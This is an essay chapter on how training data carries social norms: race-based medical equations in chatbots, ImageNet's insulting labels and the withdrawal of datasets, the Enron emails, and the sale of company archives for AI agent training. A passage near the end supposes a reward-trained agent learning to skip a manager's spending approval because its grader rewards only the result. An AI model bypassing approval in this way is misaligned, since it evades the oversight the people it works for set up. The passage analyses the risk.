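All four chatbots gave some race-based answers. When asked how to calculate eGFR, both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race, and sometimes justified this with the claim about muscle. GPT-4 said in one answer that normal lung values for Black people are 10–15% lower than for white people. When the researchers left race out of the lung question, no chatbot mentioned it. All four wrongly said that skin thickness differs between Black and white people. But all four correctly denied that white people have larger brains, and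 most answered a question about the genetics of race well.

That pattern fits the idea that post-training had dealt with the notorious claims but missed the technical ones. Omiye and colleagues suggest something similar, but they could not see the training data and say that outsiders cannot know the reasons for any particular success or failure. The lung answers are also somewhat excusable, because the American Thoracic Society had changed its guidance only in April 2023, and a chatbot that described the adjustment a month or two later was repeating what most doctors had learned. It was still passing on the old norm, and a patient would have had no way of knowing that experts had just abandoned it.

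Those models are long obsolete. Researchers testing newer ones have mostly asked whether a model treats patients differently when only their demographic details change. *Same child, different risk* (2026) reports such a bias in how models explain a child's obesity, while Vohra and Ravikiran found none in their name tests. Neither result shows whether today's chatbots still recommend the old equations. A model could give the same advice whatever the patient's name and still supply the 2009 formula when a nurse asks how to calculate eGFR. Current models probably do better because they were trained on several more years of text about the 2021 equation, and repeating the nine questions would be an easy way to check.

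### Recalculating the waiting list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based eGFR calculations from July 2022. The ban helped new patients, but thousands of Black people already on the waiting list still had start dates that the old equation had delayed. In December 2022 the network's board voted unanimously to require every kidney transplant program to correct those dates in the network's records.

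*6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023) sets out the procedure. An adult's waiting time starts when eGFR falls to 20 or dialysis begins, whichever is earlier, but time based on eGFR can't start before registration. From January 5, 2023, programs had a year to notify their patients, search old test results for Black candidates who would have qualified sooner under a race-neutral equation, and apply for the missing time. The woman with a creatinine of 2.8 would get credit from the date of that test. Programs needed to know which patients were Black to undo the adjustment, so a hospital that had deleted race from its files for fairness would have struggled to comply.

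By July 2023 the network had completed 6,103 corrections, but only 12 of 232 programs had confirmed that they were finished. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years altogether, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026). They made up 27% of the Black candidates, according to Oza's *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (2026).

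The start of the policy coincided with a rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. The study compared the periods before and after the policy began, so other changes could have contributed. Rohan Khazanchi, one of the researchers, told Oza that an increase in available kidneys in those years may explain why nobody else lost out.

He also worried that the correction missed patients who fell ill suddenly or had never had a regular doctor. A program can recalculate an old test only if someone ordered one, and these patients had no earlier creatinine results on file, while patients who saw a doctor regularly had years of them.

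## ImageNet's inherited words for people, and what withdrawing a dataset achieves

A transplant program can correct an old kidney result by putting the same creatinine level into a new equation, but a photograph labelled "loser" has no underlying measurement from which to recalculate the label. Maintainers of an image dataset can instead delete the label, delete the picture or withdraw the whole collection. Since 2019, the maintainers of several famous datasets have tried one or another of these, with very different results.

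### How dictionary entries became labels

Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began compiling WordNet, a database of English words, in 1985, according to *Tiny Images, Outsized Biases*. Its basic unit is the synset, a group of synonyms such as "auto" and "car" that share one definition. The compilers arranged the nouns in a hierarchy using the relation "is a", so that a chair is a seat and a seat is a piece of furniture. They wanted to describe English as people use it, so they included insults, as most dictionaries do. They also included words that were already going out of use, such as "washwoman" and "chimneysweep" (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022, *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*).

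ImageNet's creators, who presented it in 2009, wanted a picture collection that covered the nouns of English, so they used WordNet's ready-made list. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), an audit co-written by several of those creators, describes how the team built it. They searched for each noun on several image search engines. Only about 10% of the images such engines returned matched the noun, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. A worker saw one term, its WordNet definition and a page of candidate pictures, and clicked every picture that matched. The finished dataset had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 were categories of people.

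In 2009 the ImageNet team tried to keep insults out by dropping every synset whose definition contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". The filter missed many insults because WordNet's compilers had not marked them as such.

### The critique

The best-known criticism is *Excavating AI*, published in September 2019 by the AI scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen. They found a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", a young woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". The hierarchy also contained moral judgements, such as placing "bisexual" under "sensualist". They compare this with the Library of Congress, which until 1972 shelved books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes".

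WordNet's compilers had only defined the word "kleptomaniac". It became an accusation when ImageNet's creators used it as a label. The workers who approved the match were sorting about 50 images a minute, and Yang and colleagues add that people tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. So nobody had to defend the claim that the woman on the towel steals.

To show what a model would learn from these categories, Crawford and Paglen had one trained only on them and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*. Visitors uploaded a photograph, and the program drew a box around each face and labelled it, often with an insult. Its makers were open that this was a demonstration, not a survey of products in use, but it meets the three-part test more cleanly than most cases do. The norm is in the labels, and the model repeats it. Changing the records also changes the model, almost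 by definition, because a classifier can only assign labels from the list it was trained on, so removing "snob" before training would prevent it from labelling anyone a snob.

Crawford and Paglen thought deleting insults would not be enough, because their deeper objection was to the assumption that a photograph shows what kind of person someone is. ImageNet had separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", though a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. A filter for slurs would keep both categories because neither term is offensive.

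### The ImageNet team's audit

Yang and colleagues examined both problems. First, twelve graduate students in their department flagged as unsafe every person category they judged offensive in itself, such as a slur, or potentially offensive when applied to a stranger, such as "orphan", "separatist" or "Zen Buddhist". Next, online workers rated how easily each remaining term called up a mental image, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers treated an average below 4 as a sign that a category could not be recognised from a picture.

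| Verdict | Categories | Images | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | Remove |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | Flag as unsuitable for training |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 | Keep |
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 | |

Fewer than 6% of the person categories therefore met the team's own standards for use. Luccioni and colleagues report that the team removed the 600,000 images in 2019 and, in 2021, blurred the faces of people who appear incidentally in other pictures. In a statement quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen applauded the removal as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues.

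The rating for how easily people can picture a word is only a rough guide to what a camera can capture. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, presumably because many of the raters have a daughter or know one, but nothing in a photograph of a woman shows that she is a daughter, which is true of every woman. "Bookworm" narrowly missed the cutoff, at 3.77.

The researchers also tested whether a model could learn categories that people found hard to picture. They trained a standard image classifier on 143 of the safe categories, with 700 training pictures for each. It was right 63.8% of the time on the easily pictured categories and 53.0% on the others. Guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time, so the model had learned a good deal about categories that supposedly have no visible sign. Its accuracy reached 89% for "ancient", a person who lived in ancient times, because the search engines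 had returned pictures of artefacts and the workers had not rejected them. A search for "Bahamian" tends to return people in traditional costume. High accuracy on such a category may only mean that the model has learned a stereotype.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) think that people would have found ImageNet's insulting labels offensive in 2009 too, so they doubt that the labels reflect the values of an earlier time. They suggest that the changes over the following decade were in public concern about datasets, the academic rewards for criticising them, and ideas about what a dataset's creators owe to others. On this view, ImageNet inherited the words from the 1980s and kept them through inattention. The pictures of people went offline in January 2019, eight months before Crawford and Paglen's essay appeared, so the essay cannot have been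 the only prompt for the repair.

### Three categories out of a thousand

Most research described as using ImageNet used a smaller version, made for an annual competition that ended in 2017. Yang and colleagues count only three kinds of people among its 1,000 categories: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. (Crawford and Paglen slightly overstate this when they write that this version had no "person" category at all.) A typical ImageNet model of the 2010s therefore never learned to label anyone a loser or a snob, so *ImageNet Roulette* is a poor guide to how such models behaved.

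The point weakens the critique but doesn't refute it. Some important models, including Google's Vision Transformer of 2020, were trained on the full version. The small version also contains many people, who appear in pictures of other things, such as dogs and musical instruments. Removing insulting categories doesn't address two problems for which Yang and colleagues cite research: models trained on the small version made mistakes consistent with racial stereotypes, and most of its pictures came from Europe and the United States.

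### Withdrawing Tiny Images

Another dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, took far more from WordNet, with less checking. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled it in 2006. They copied more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*, and a program downloaded whatever images the search engines returned for each. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane published an audit of the dataset. Its labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester", and nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the N-word, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*.

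The creators took the dataset offline that summer, apologised, said it would not return, and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it. They argued that removing the offensive nouns, as ImageNet's team had done, would not work. The collection has 79.3 million pictures, and at 32 by 32 pixels each, they are often too small for a person to tell what they show. An offensive picture under a harmless noun would have been very hard to find. A partial repair was more reasonable for ImageNet because its workers had already looked at each picture once.

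Two well-known small datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, consist of pictures selected from Tiny Images. Students and researchers use them to try out new methods, and Luccioni and colleagues note that both stayed in circulation after the withdrawal. Whether this matters is debatable. CIFAR-10's creators had people label its pictures afresh, and its ten categories are animals and vehicles, so the slurs did not carry over. But nobody asked the owners of the pictures in either dataset for permission, and the withdrawal notice did not settle whether that objection applied to these datasets too.

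### Two face datasets that stayed in use

The next two datasets reflect the norm that anyone may collect images of a stranger's face for research if a camera can record it or a search engine can find it. Unlike ImageNet, they did not inherit insulting words.

Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to help others develop face recognition. It contained about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people they called celebrities. Harvey (2021), in *Microsoft Celeb*, found that these people included 798 journalists, along with academics, activists and several prominent critics of surveillance. DukeMTMC, also from 2016, was video of people walking around Duke University's campus, made for testing systems that follow a person from one camera to the next. Companies linked to mass surveillance used both datasets in their research.

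After investigations by Harvey and his colleague Jules LaPlace and by the *Financial Times*, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC went offline in April 2019. Microsoft told the newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". In a statement quoted by Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*, it said that an employee who had since left had run the site. Microsoft did not mention ethics. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's research ethics rules, which had required the team to film indoors and to protect the data. The dataset's web page simply stopped working. Neither Microsoft nor the DukeMTMC team asked anyone to stop using the data.

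In June 2019 MS-Celeb-1M reappeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers. That October a face recognition contest with a $5,000 prize from Huawei offered cropped versions of the pictures for download. In November, Harvey reports, Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that used the dataset and released a smaller version of it.

### Counting the papers

Peng and colleagues measured how common such use was. In December 2020 they used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, to collect papers that cited either dataset or one of its well-known derivatives. A derivative here is a dataset or model that someone else built from the original. They found 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M and 1,393 for DukeMTMC, and drew a 20% sample of each, spread across the years of publication. One of the researchers then read the sampled papers to see which had actually used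 the data. Among those published in 2020, at least eight months after the takedowns, he found 127 uses:

| What the 2020 papers used | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| A derivative dataset | 17 | 72 |
| A model already trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Total in the 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

Scaled up to all the papers, this is roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in one year. Peng and colleagues regard their figures as minimums, because they knew of no way to find every derivative. But some of the 2020 papers must have been under way before April 2019, and some of their authors may never have heard about the takedowns. The counts also don't measure how many uses the takedowns prevented. They do show that removing the original file left most of the supply available, since 63 of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC came from a single derivative that stayed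 online throughout, a set of cropped images of people for recognising the same person in different places.

Taking down the websites also removed the datasets' licences. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution, but after the takedown users could find the licence only in a web archive. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and only three repeated the non-commercial condition. In online discussions of whether dataset licences cover models trained on the data, one person wrote that almost everyone assumes they don't, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

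### A procedure for withdrawing a dataset

Luccioni and colleagues compared six withdrawn or partly withdrawn datasets, including these four, and found that only Tiny Images' creators had told people to stop using the data. They proposed a standard procedure for dataset deprecation, a maintainer's formal notice that a dataset should no longer be used. It centres on a public report with six parts:

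1. The maintainers explain why they are withdrawing the dataset, what harm it could do and to whom.
2. They describe how they will close off access, tell existing users and limit further use, and they list the derivatives that may need withdrawing too.
3. They give users a way to appeal, and name a contact who will answer.
4. They set a timetable that allows for appeals but moves faster if the data is doing serious harm.
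5. They keep a copy out of public reach, and state who may study it and under what conditions.
6. Conferences ask authors to confirm that they have not used withdrawn datasets, and may reject papers that did.

One proposal for withdrawing datasets uses an invented example, FaceFeels, which has six million faces scraped from the internet and labelled with emotions. The laboratory responsible for it emails everyone who applied to download it, and asks another site that hosts a copy to replace it with a notice. Users have 30 days to appeal, and the laboratory answers within 15 days. It then removes the files, but keeps a copy for researchers who audit systems for fairness.

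A DOI and a central list of withdrawn datasets would both support the report. A DOI is a permanent identifier, like those journals give to articles, and it would still lead to the report after the data had been removed. Luccioni and colleagues cite a finding that only about 3% of computer-vision datasets had one. A large conference or professional body would run the list, and anybody could also use it to report a problem with a dataset.

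The fifth part answers a complaint in *Excavating AI*, which Crawford also worked on. She and Paglen had objected that when a dataset disappears, outsiders can no longer trace where a working system got its biases. Archivists face the same choice between protecting people and preserving evidence when they decide whether to remove holdings.

The procedure has weak points. A month's public notice gives people time to download a last copy, and Peng and colleagues found several Reddit posts from people looking for the two face datasets after the takedowns. A maintainer who fears a lawsuit has an incentive to be vague about why they withdrew a dataset, as Luccioni and colleagues concede. Authors can declare a dataset only if they know they used it. In 42 of 446 cases, Peng and colleagues could not work out which dataset or derivative a paper had used, even after reading it for that purpose.

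### Has anyone adopted it?

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, now has measures resembling two parts of the idea, the publication check and the central list. In its code of ethics, it tells authors not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except for audit or critical assessment, and points them to a NeurIPS list of deprecated datasets. In the code, NeurIPS does not mention the 2022 framework or ask maintainers for a report, a timetable or an appeals process.

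The rule also has a gap, because it covers only datasets "taken down by the original author". The derivatives that kept DukeMTMC in use had different authors, who had not taken them down. Unless the list names such derivatives, a researcher could follow the wording of the code and still use one, as 72 of the 73 DukeMTMC papers did. Much face recognition research also appears at specialist computer-vision conferences, which NeurIPS does not govern.

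Other papers were still making the same proposals years later. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that sites that host datasets set up a deprecation process, and notes that withdrawn datasets still appear in peer-reviewed papers. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, started from uncertainty about whether researchers manage datasets consistently. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a similar procedure for benchmarks and would let government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups publish their own lists. These outside lists would help with abandoned datasets, which have nobody left to withdraw them. They would also give a say to outsiders with their own motives, so the proposal asks those groups for extra transparency.

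### LAION-5B, a withdrawal with a replacement

The withdrawal of LAION-5B is a more recent test, on a much larger scale. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released the dataset in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with its caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 3,000 of the links led to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset offline at once. In August 2024 it published a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, after child-protection organisations helped it find and remove 2,236 links.

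Unlike Microsoft, LAION gave the real reason for the withdrawal, offered users a replacement, and made the new version easy to compare with the old one, so that anyone with a copy could find the bad entries and delete them. Possessing such images is also a crime almost everywhere, which may have helped, whereas no law gave the holders of DukeMTMC a comparable reason to check their hard drives.

But the method does not carry over well to inherited norms. Child-protection organisations keep lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a program can check billions of entries against them. LAION removed about one link in every 2.6 million. No such list exists for condescension, so a program cannot find a caption that calls a female doctor a nurse in the same way. If such captions are common enough, deleting a few thousand makes little difference. ImageNet's insults were easier to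 remove than most norms because the team had a list of 2,832 terms to read.

### Models that have already learned

A trained model is a set of numbers and no longer needs the pictures it was trained on, so deleting the dataset does not change the model. This is why 26 of the MS-Celeb-1M papers could draw on the dataset without using its photographs. Runway, which had published an early version of Stable Diffusion, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the week that LAION issued its replacement dataset. Runway described this as a planned retirement of old research models. By then people had been downloading the model for almost two years.

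A regulator can order a company to delete the model as well. Luccioni and colleagues describe a 2021 settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission found that Ever, a photo storage company, had misled its customers about using their pictures to train face recognition. Ever had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the models it had developed with customers' photos. Such an order works when one company holds both the data and the model, but it would have done little about MS-Celeb-1M, whose derivatives were held by unrelated parties in many countries.

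A developer who wants to keep a useful model can retrain it from scratch without the unwanted data. This is often affordable for an image classifier. Yang and colleagues trained theirs in two days on one consumer graphics card. Retraining a large language model or image generator can cost many millions of dollars, so a developer is more likely to leave the data out of the next model than to rebuild the current one.

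Machine unlearning is a set of methods for removing the influence of particular examples from a model with less computation than full retraining. One version has to be set up before training. Suppose a developer had divided ImageNet's 14.2 million pictures at random into 20 parts, trained a separate model on each, and let the 20 models vote. If one woman asked for her photograph to be removed, the developer would retrain only the model that had seen it, which would take a twentieth of the computation. But the 600,040 pictures in the unsafe categories would be spread over all 20 parts, about 30,000 in each, so removing them would mean retraining every model. The method therefore saves no computation when the target is a norm that runs through the whole collection.

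Other methods adjust a finished model, for example by training it to do badly on the examples it should forget while checking that it still does well on everything else. They need no advance planning and much less computing. However, researchers have often recovered the supposedly forgotten material with a little more training, which suggests that these methods can hide information without erasing it. The methods also need someone to specify what the model should forget. A developer can point to a book or a set of photographs, but to remove an attitude spread across millions of captions, she would have to find examples of it and then decide how much ordinary knowledge about people she was willing to lose with it.

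## Enron's emails and the market in company archives

Office email is full of attitudes that few companies write down as rules, such as those about who may give a blunt order and who has to ask nicely. Researchers have studied these attitudes most closely in the emails of Enron, a Houston energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud. These emails later went into a corpus for training language models. AI companies are now buying much larger archives from businesses that have closed, partly to build simulated offices where AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) can practise.

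### How a fraud investigation produced a standard corpus

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission collected Enron's internal email while investigating abuses during an energy crisis in the western states. In 2003 it published part of the collection, which Ball (2025), in *Still on Dial-Up*, calls "an extraordinary act of transparency". (Craig Ball is a trial lawyer who examined computer evidence for the plaintiffs in a case involving Enron.)

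Leslie Kaelbling of MIT later bought the dataset and found many faults in it. Staff at the research institute SRI, notably Melinda Gervasio, repaired them, and Carnegie Mellon University put the result online. According to EnronData's *CALO Enron Email Dataset*, this version has about 500,000 messages from 150 people, most of them senior managers. It omits attachments and some messages that employees had asked to have deleted. The repairs were part of CALO, short for "A Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes", so people were preparing these emails for an AI assistant some twenty years before the current trade in office archives.

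The corpus became the standard one because it was free, lawful to use, large and made up of real emails. Levendowski cites it as an example of low-friction data. Companies that sell software for searching evidence in lawsuits still use it in their demonstrations. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) points out that it also appeals to linguists because Enron's organisational structure is known, so they can check what people wrote against who managed whom.

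### Rank and gender in the emails

*Power Networks* (Lam, Xu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a neural network could tell which of two Enron employees was the boss. The researchers hid greetings and signatures, left out pairs of equal rank, and trained the network on some of the remaining pairs. The best version picked the superior 83.0% of the time when given everything two people had written to each other, plus the average length of their emails and number of recipients. Given a single email thread, it was right 80.4% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, and older methods scored 70.0% and 73.0%.

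The network seemed to associate "let me know who you'd like us to work with" with subordinates and "we need to end all payments" with superiors. Its mistakes were understandable. It misclassified one subordinate who sounded like a boss when telling people not to use a file server, and one boss who sounded like a subordinate when thanking people and wishing them a happy holiday.

Seniority is harder to see in who emails whom. *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (2014) ranks employees by several measures of how central they were to the company's email traffic. Only two of the main executives appeared in any of the top-ten lists, and on one measure most of the top ten were lawyers.

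Prabhakaran and Rambow (2017), in *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power*, asked whether men and women used their rank differently. They looked up the gender of the 145 best-represented employees individually. For everyone else, they compared first names with American baby-name records from 1931 to 1977, and assigned a gender only if at least 95% of people with the name shared it. They identified the sender's gender for 87% of the messages, about two thirds of which came from men. When they tested the name-matching method on the 145 known employees, it got some wrong because an executive's name field also contained the name of a secretary of the other sex.

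They then counted what they call overt displays of power, wording that leaves the reader less room to refuse. "I need the report by end of Friday" is one, while "Could you please try to send the report by end of Friday" is not. Male superiors averaged 0.135 of these per thread, or about one every seven threads, noticeably more than any other group. Female superiors averaged 0.072, the lowest figure of any group, though the difference between them and subordinates of either sex was not statistically significant.

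The count came from a classifier trained on 122 hand-labelled threads. The classifier was fairly unreliable, with an F-measure (a score that drops when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms) of 54%. If it made the same errors for both sexes, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. But it may have been better at recognising the way men give orders, which would exaggerate the gap. The analysis also covered only threads in which the researchers could identify every participant's gender, which excluded many messages to large groups. Even so, the result agrees with earlier case studies of managers in other workplaces, so it is reasonable evidence that Enron's emails contain a gendered norm about authority.

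### Does a model learn anything from 0.14% of its text?

In 2020 the research group EleutherAI released the Pile, a training corpus of 825 GiB (a GiB is roughly a billion characters of English) from 22 sources. *The Pile*, by Gao, Biderman and colleagues, explains that they included Enron's emails so that models would learn what email is like, because their other sources contained very little of it. The emails take up 0.88 GiB. Each pass through the corpus includes them twice, and they make up 0.14% of the text in that pass, the smallest share of any source.

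No published experiment seems to show that Enron's emails changed how any language model behaves. Gao, Biderman and colleagues compared models trained on the Pile with models trained on two collections of web pages, but the Pile differs from those collections in too many ways to isolate the effect of one source. Lam and colleagues trained a network on the emails, and it learned to recognise rank because they gave it the correct ranks during training. A model trained only to predict text may or may not learn the same pattern.

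A proper experiment would train several models on each of two versions of the Pile, one with the Enron emails and one with the same amount of email from another source, such as a charity run mostly by women. If the Enron emails were deleted and not replaced, the second version would contain hardly any email, and models trained on it might write odd messages for that reason alone. Each model would then write the same request from a manager called Susan and from one called John. If John's requests were blunter than Susan's by a wider margin in the Enron models than in the others, the Enron emails would be the likely cause.

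She would probably find no gap at 0.14%, since novels and websites also contain plenty of men giving orders. She could then raise the share to 1% and 10%. If a gap appeared only at 10%, the Enron emails in the real Pile probably made little difference. A university could answer this question, unlike most questions about training data, because EleutherAI published the code for building alternative versions of the Pile and the models could be small.

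The Enron messages that Lam and colleagues print are about planning software, file transfers and a draft letter. If a model learned anything from the corpus, it was more likely ordinary office manners than accounting fraud, which is what people usually mean when they joke that AI learned business ethics from Enron.

### Two arguments about Enron's legacy

Zimmer (2026), in *Outlier and collapse*, connects Enron to today's foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. The Enron corpus brought one of the first big increases in the amount of natural language available for machine learning, and he traces current training sets back to it. He also compares Enron's fall to model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when developers train models on text that earlier models generated. In both cases, he argues, a system becomes poisoned by its own projection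 of reality.

The comparison fits Enron, which booked profits it expected to make in later years as if it had already earned them. But the resemblance is no reason to think that Enron's emails cause model collapse, because people wrote those emails and model collapse comes from training on AI-generated text.

Zimmer also asks, more usefully, why theft, scandal and fraud lie behind so many prominent training sets. The Pile is an example, since 12.07% of it is Books3, a set of books copied from a private file-sharing site. Part of the reason may be that companies and individuals keep their correspondence private, so outsiders tend to get it only when something has gone badly wrong.

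Ball wants lawyers to stop testing search software on Enron's emails because they predate smartphones, Slack (a workplace chat program) and links to shared files. For teaching, he uses about 50,000 emails of the political adviser John Podesta, which were stolen and published. He admits this is "ethically and legally fraught". For wider use, he suggests synthetic emails, government emails released under freedom of information laws, and anonymised donations from companies.

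His case for retiring the corpus is about technology, and he does not object to the manners of 2001. It would apply less strongly to language models, which need examples of email more than current file formats. Retiring the corpus would also take away the only large company archive where outsiders can easily study how bosses write. Ball thinks there will probably never be another release like it, because of privacy law and because companies now fight to keep such material secret.

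### Selling a closed company's messages

A year after Ball made that prediction, Google agreed to buy a far larger archive, the internal data of Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction in August with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, had offered $7.5 million, according to Huxiu's *Spirit Airlines破产后内部数据被Google千万美元收购用于AI训练* (2026).

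Most reports put the archive at 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, another chat program, which works out to 1.7 cents per message. But SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a November court filing that lists 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items. By that count, Google paid about 0.4 cents per item, and the archive has nearly 4,000 times as many emails as the Enron corpus. Ball is still right in one respect, because Google doesn't have to let anyone else read the emails.

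Most sales are much smaller. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, launched a service called Asset Hub in April 2026 to sell their code, documents, emails and Slack messages. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, citing Forbes, reports nearly 100 deals in the previous year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company. Landymore, in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, adds that founders had recovered over $1 million in total. Unless the total was well over $1 million, the typical payment was close to $10,000.

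By October there had been more than 150 deals, and SimpleClosure expected to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Keelan Miskell, who had closed a cryptocurrency startup, received about $25,000 for its code and was waiting for perhaps $15,000 more for its workplace data. A rival firm, Sunset, also has a growing resale business.

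Companies now receive offers for their records even if they have not failed. Eight days after the startup Warmly announced its sale to a larger firm, Mercor offered it up to $300,000 for its chats, files, task records and meeting transcripts, according to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Warmly's founder refused. The same report says that Protege, a company that vets business data for sale, had handled at least $100 million of deals so far in 2026, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) recounts that by November, brokers were offering companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files.

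### Why buyers want real offices

Public text contains many finished answers but few records of how people reached them. 财联社's report gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A support ticket records the complaint, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email describes the fix, and a code repository stores the change. Together, these records show an agent how people solved the problem, which no single one does.

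Buyers also want the messiness of real company records. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a mock business for agents to practise in, told Forbes that "the noise in the real-world environments is required" to test models accurately. According to Newsroom America, Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which builds similar environments, thinks a Slack archive full of varied, deep conversations can be more valuable than all the chats, email and calendars of another business.

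These people have something to sell or a purchase to justify. No company has released tests that compare training on real workplace data with the alternatives, so training on invented offices might work nearly as well.

### Predicting an archive and practising in one

A developer can use an archive in two quite different ways. The first is ordinary pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what each employee wrote next. The second is reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The developer is then trying to raise the average score:

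average score = Σ p(attempt) × score(attempt)

Here p(attempt) is the probability that the agent approaches the task in a particular way, and the sum runs over all possible approaches. Developers call the simulated workplace a reinforcement learning gym. Its builders use the archive to fill it with documents, messages and unfinished work.

One task Gizmodo mentions is planning a colleague's birthday celebration. Suppose that at a startup, now closed, two junior women organised every birthday while the engineers made excuses. A model trained to predict the archive's text will learn to write cheerful offers from the junior women and excuses from the engineers, whether or not any party took place.

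An agent in the simulated office gets a calendar, a chat program and some simulated colleagues, and it scores a point if there is a cake in the meeting room by Friday. It isn't rewarded for imitating anyone. But if the developer based the colleagues on the old messages, the two juniors will agree to help and the engineers won't. After a few hundred attempts, the agent asks the juniors first because doing so earns the point. It may keep this habit in a real office, where the engineers might be happy to help.

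The scoring can also create a norm the archive never contained. Suppose everyone at the startup asked a manager before spending more than $50. If the grader checks only for cake, the agent may learn to skip the approval, since asking takes time and earns no points. The developer could also deduct points for unapproved spending, or for asking the same person every time, which would train the agent out of a habit the company had.

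In pretraining, the main risk is that a model copies the employees' tone and their deference to rank. When an agent is trained with rewards, the norms it learns depend largely on what the developer chose to reward, so reading the archive is not enough to predict them. This difference partly answers Landymore's doubt about whether a failed business is a good source of training data. A predictive model would copy the company's bad habits along with the good ones, but an agent can fail with the company's old methods and find better ones, provided the grader scores the better methods higher. Many startups also fail for reasons that have little to do with how they answered support tickets.

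To run the experiment on agents, a researcher would therefore keep the tasks and scoring the same and change only the office. One group of agents would practise in the startup's archive, and another in the archive of an office where the engineers had organised half the birthdays. The researcher would then put both groups in a third office and count whom each group asked.

### Consent and the removal of names

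Enron's employees never agreed to have their emails used as a corpus, and most people whose messages are now for sale have not been asked either. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Forbes that workplace messages are not generic data: "It's identifiable people." The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that employers should get workers' express consent before selling their messages, but that no federal law bans sales without it. The money usually goes to senior creditors and investors, and employees get nothing.

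Spirit's flight attendants won some protection. Their union challenged the sale, and 121 members of Congress criticised it. Google then agreed to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary and safety records and identity documents. Google was originally going to choose the firm that removed names and other personal details. Now an independent assessor whom the union helps to choose must review the result, and Google has promised not to try to identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that somebody always finds a way to connect the details once such a dataset has been copied or breached.

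SimpleClosure also removes personal details before a sale. Bobby Samuels, Protege's chief executive, warned that if a seller does this badly, private information could turn up in a model's output. Even careful removal protects privacy but leaves the norms in place. Lam and colleagues hid the greetings and signatures in Enron's emails, and their network still usually identified who was in charge. Prabhakaran and Rambow, however, needed first names to discover that male bosses gave blunter orders than female ones. If Google's assessor is thorough, a model could still learn that kind of pattern from Spirit's messages, but a researcher would find it much harder to detect.

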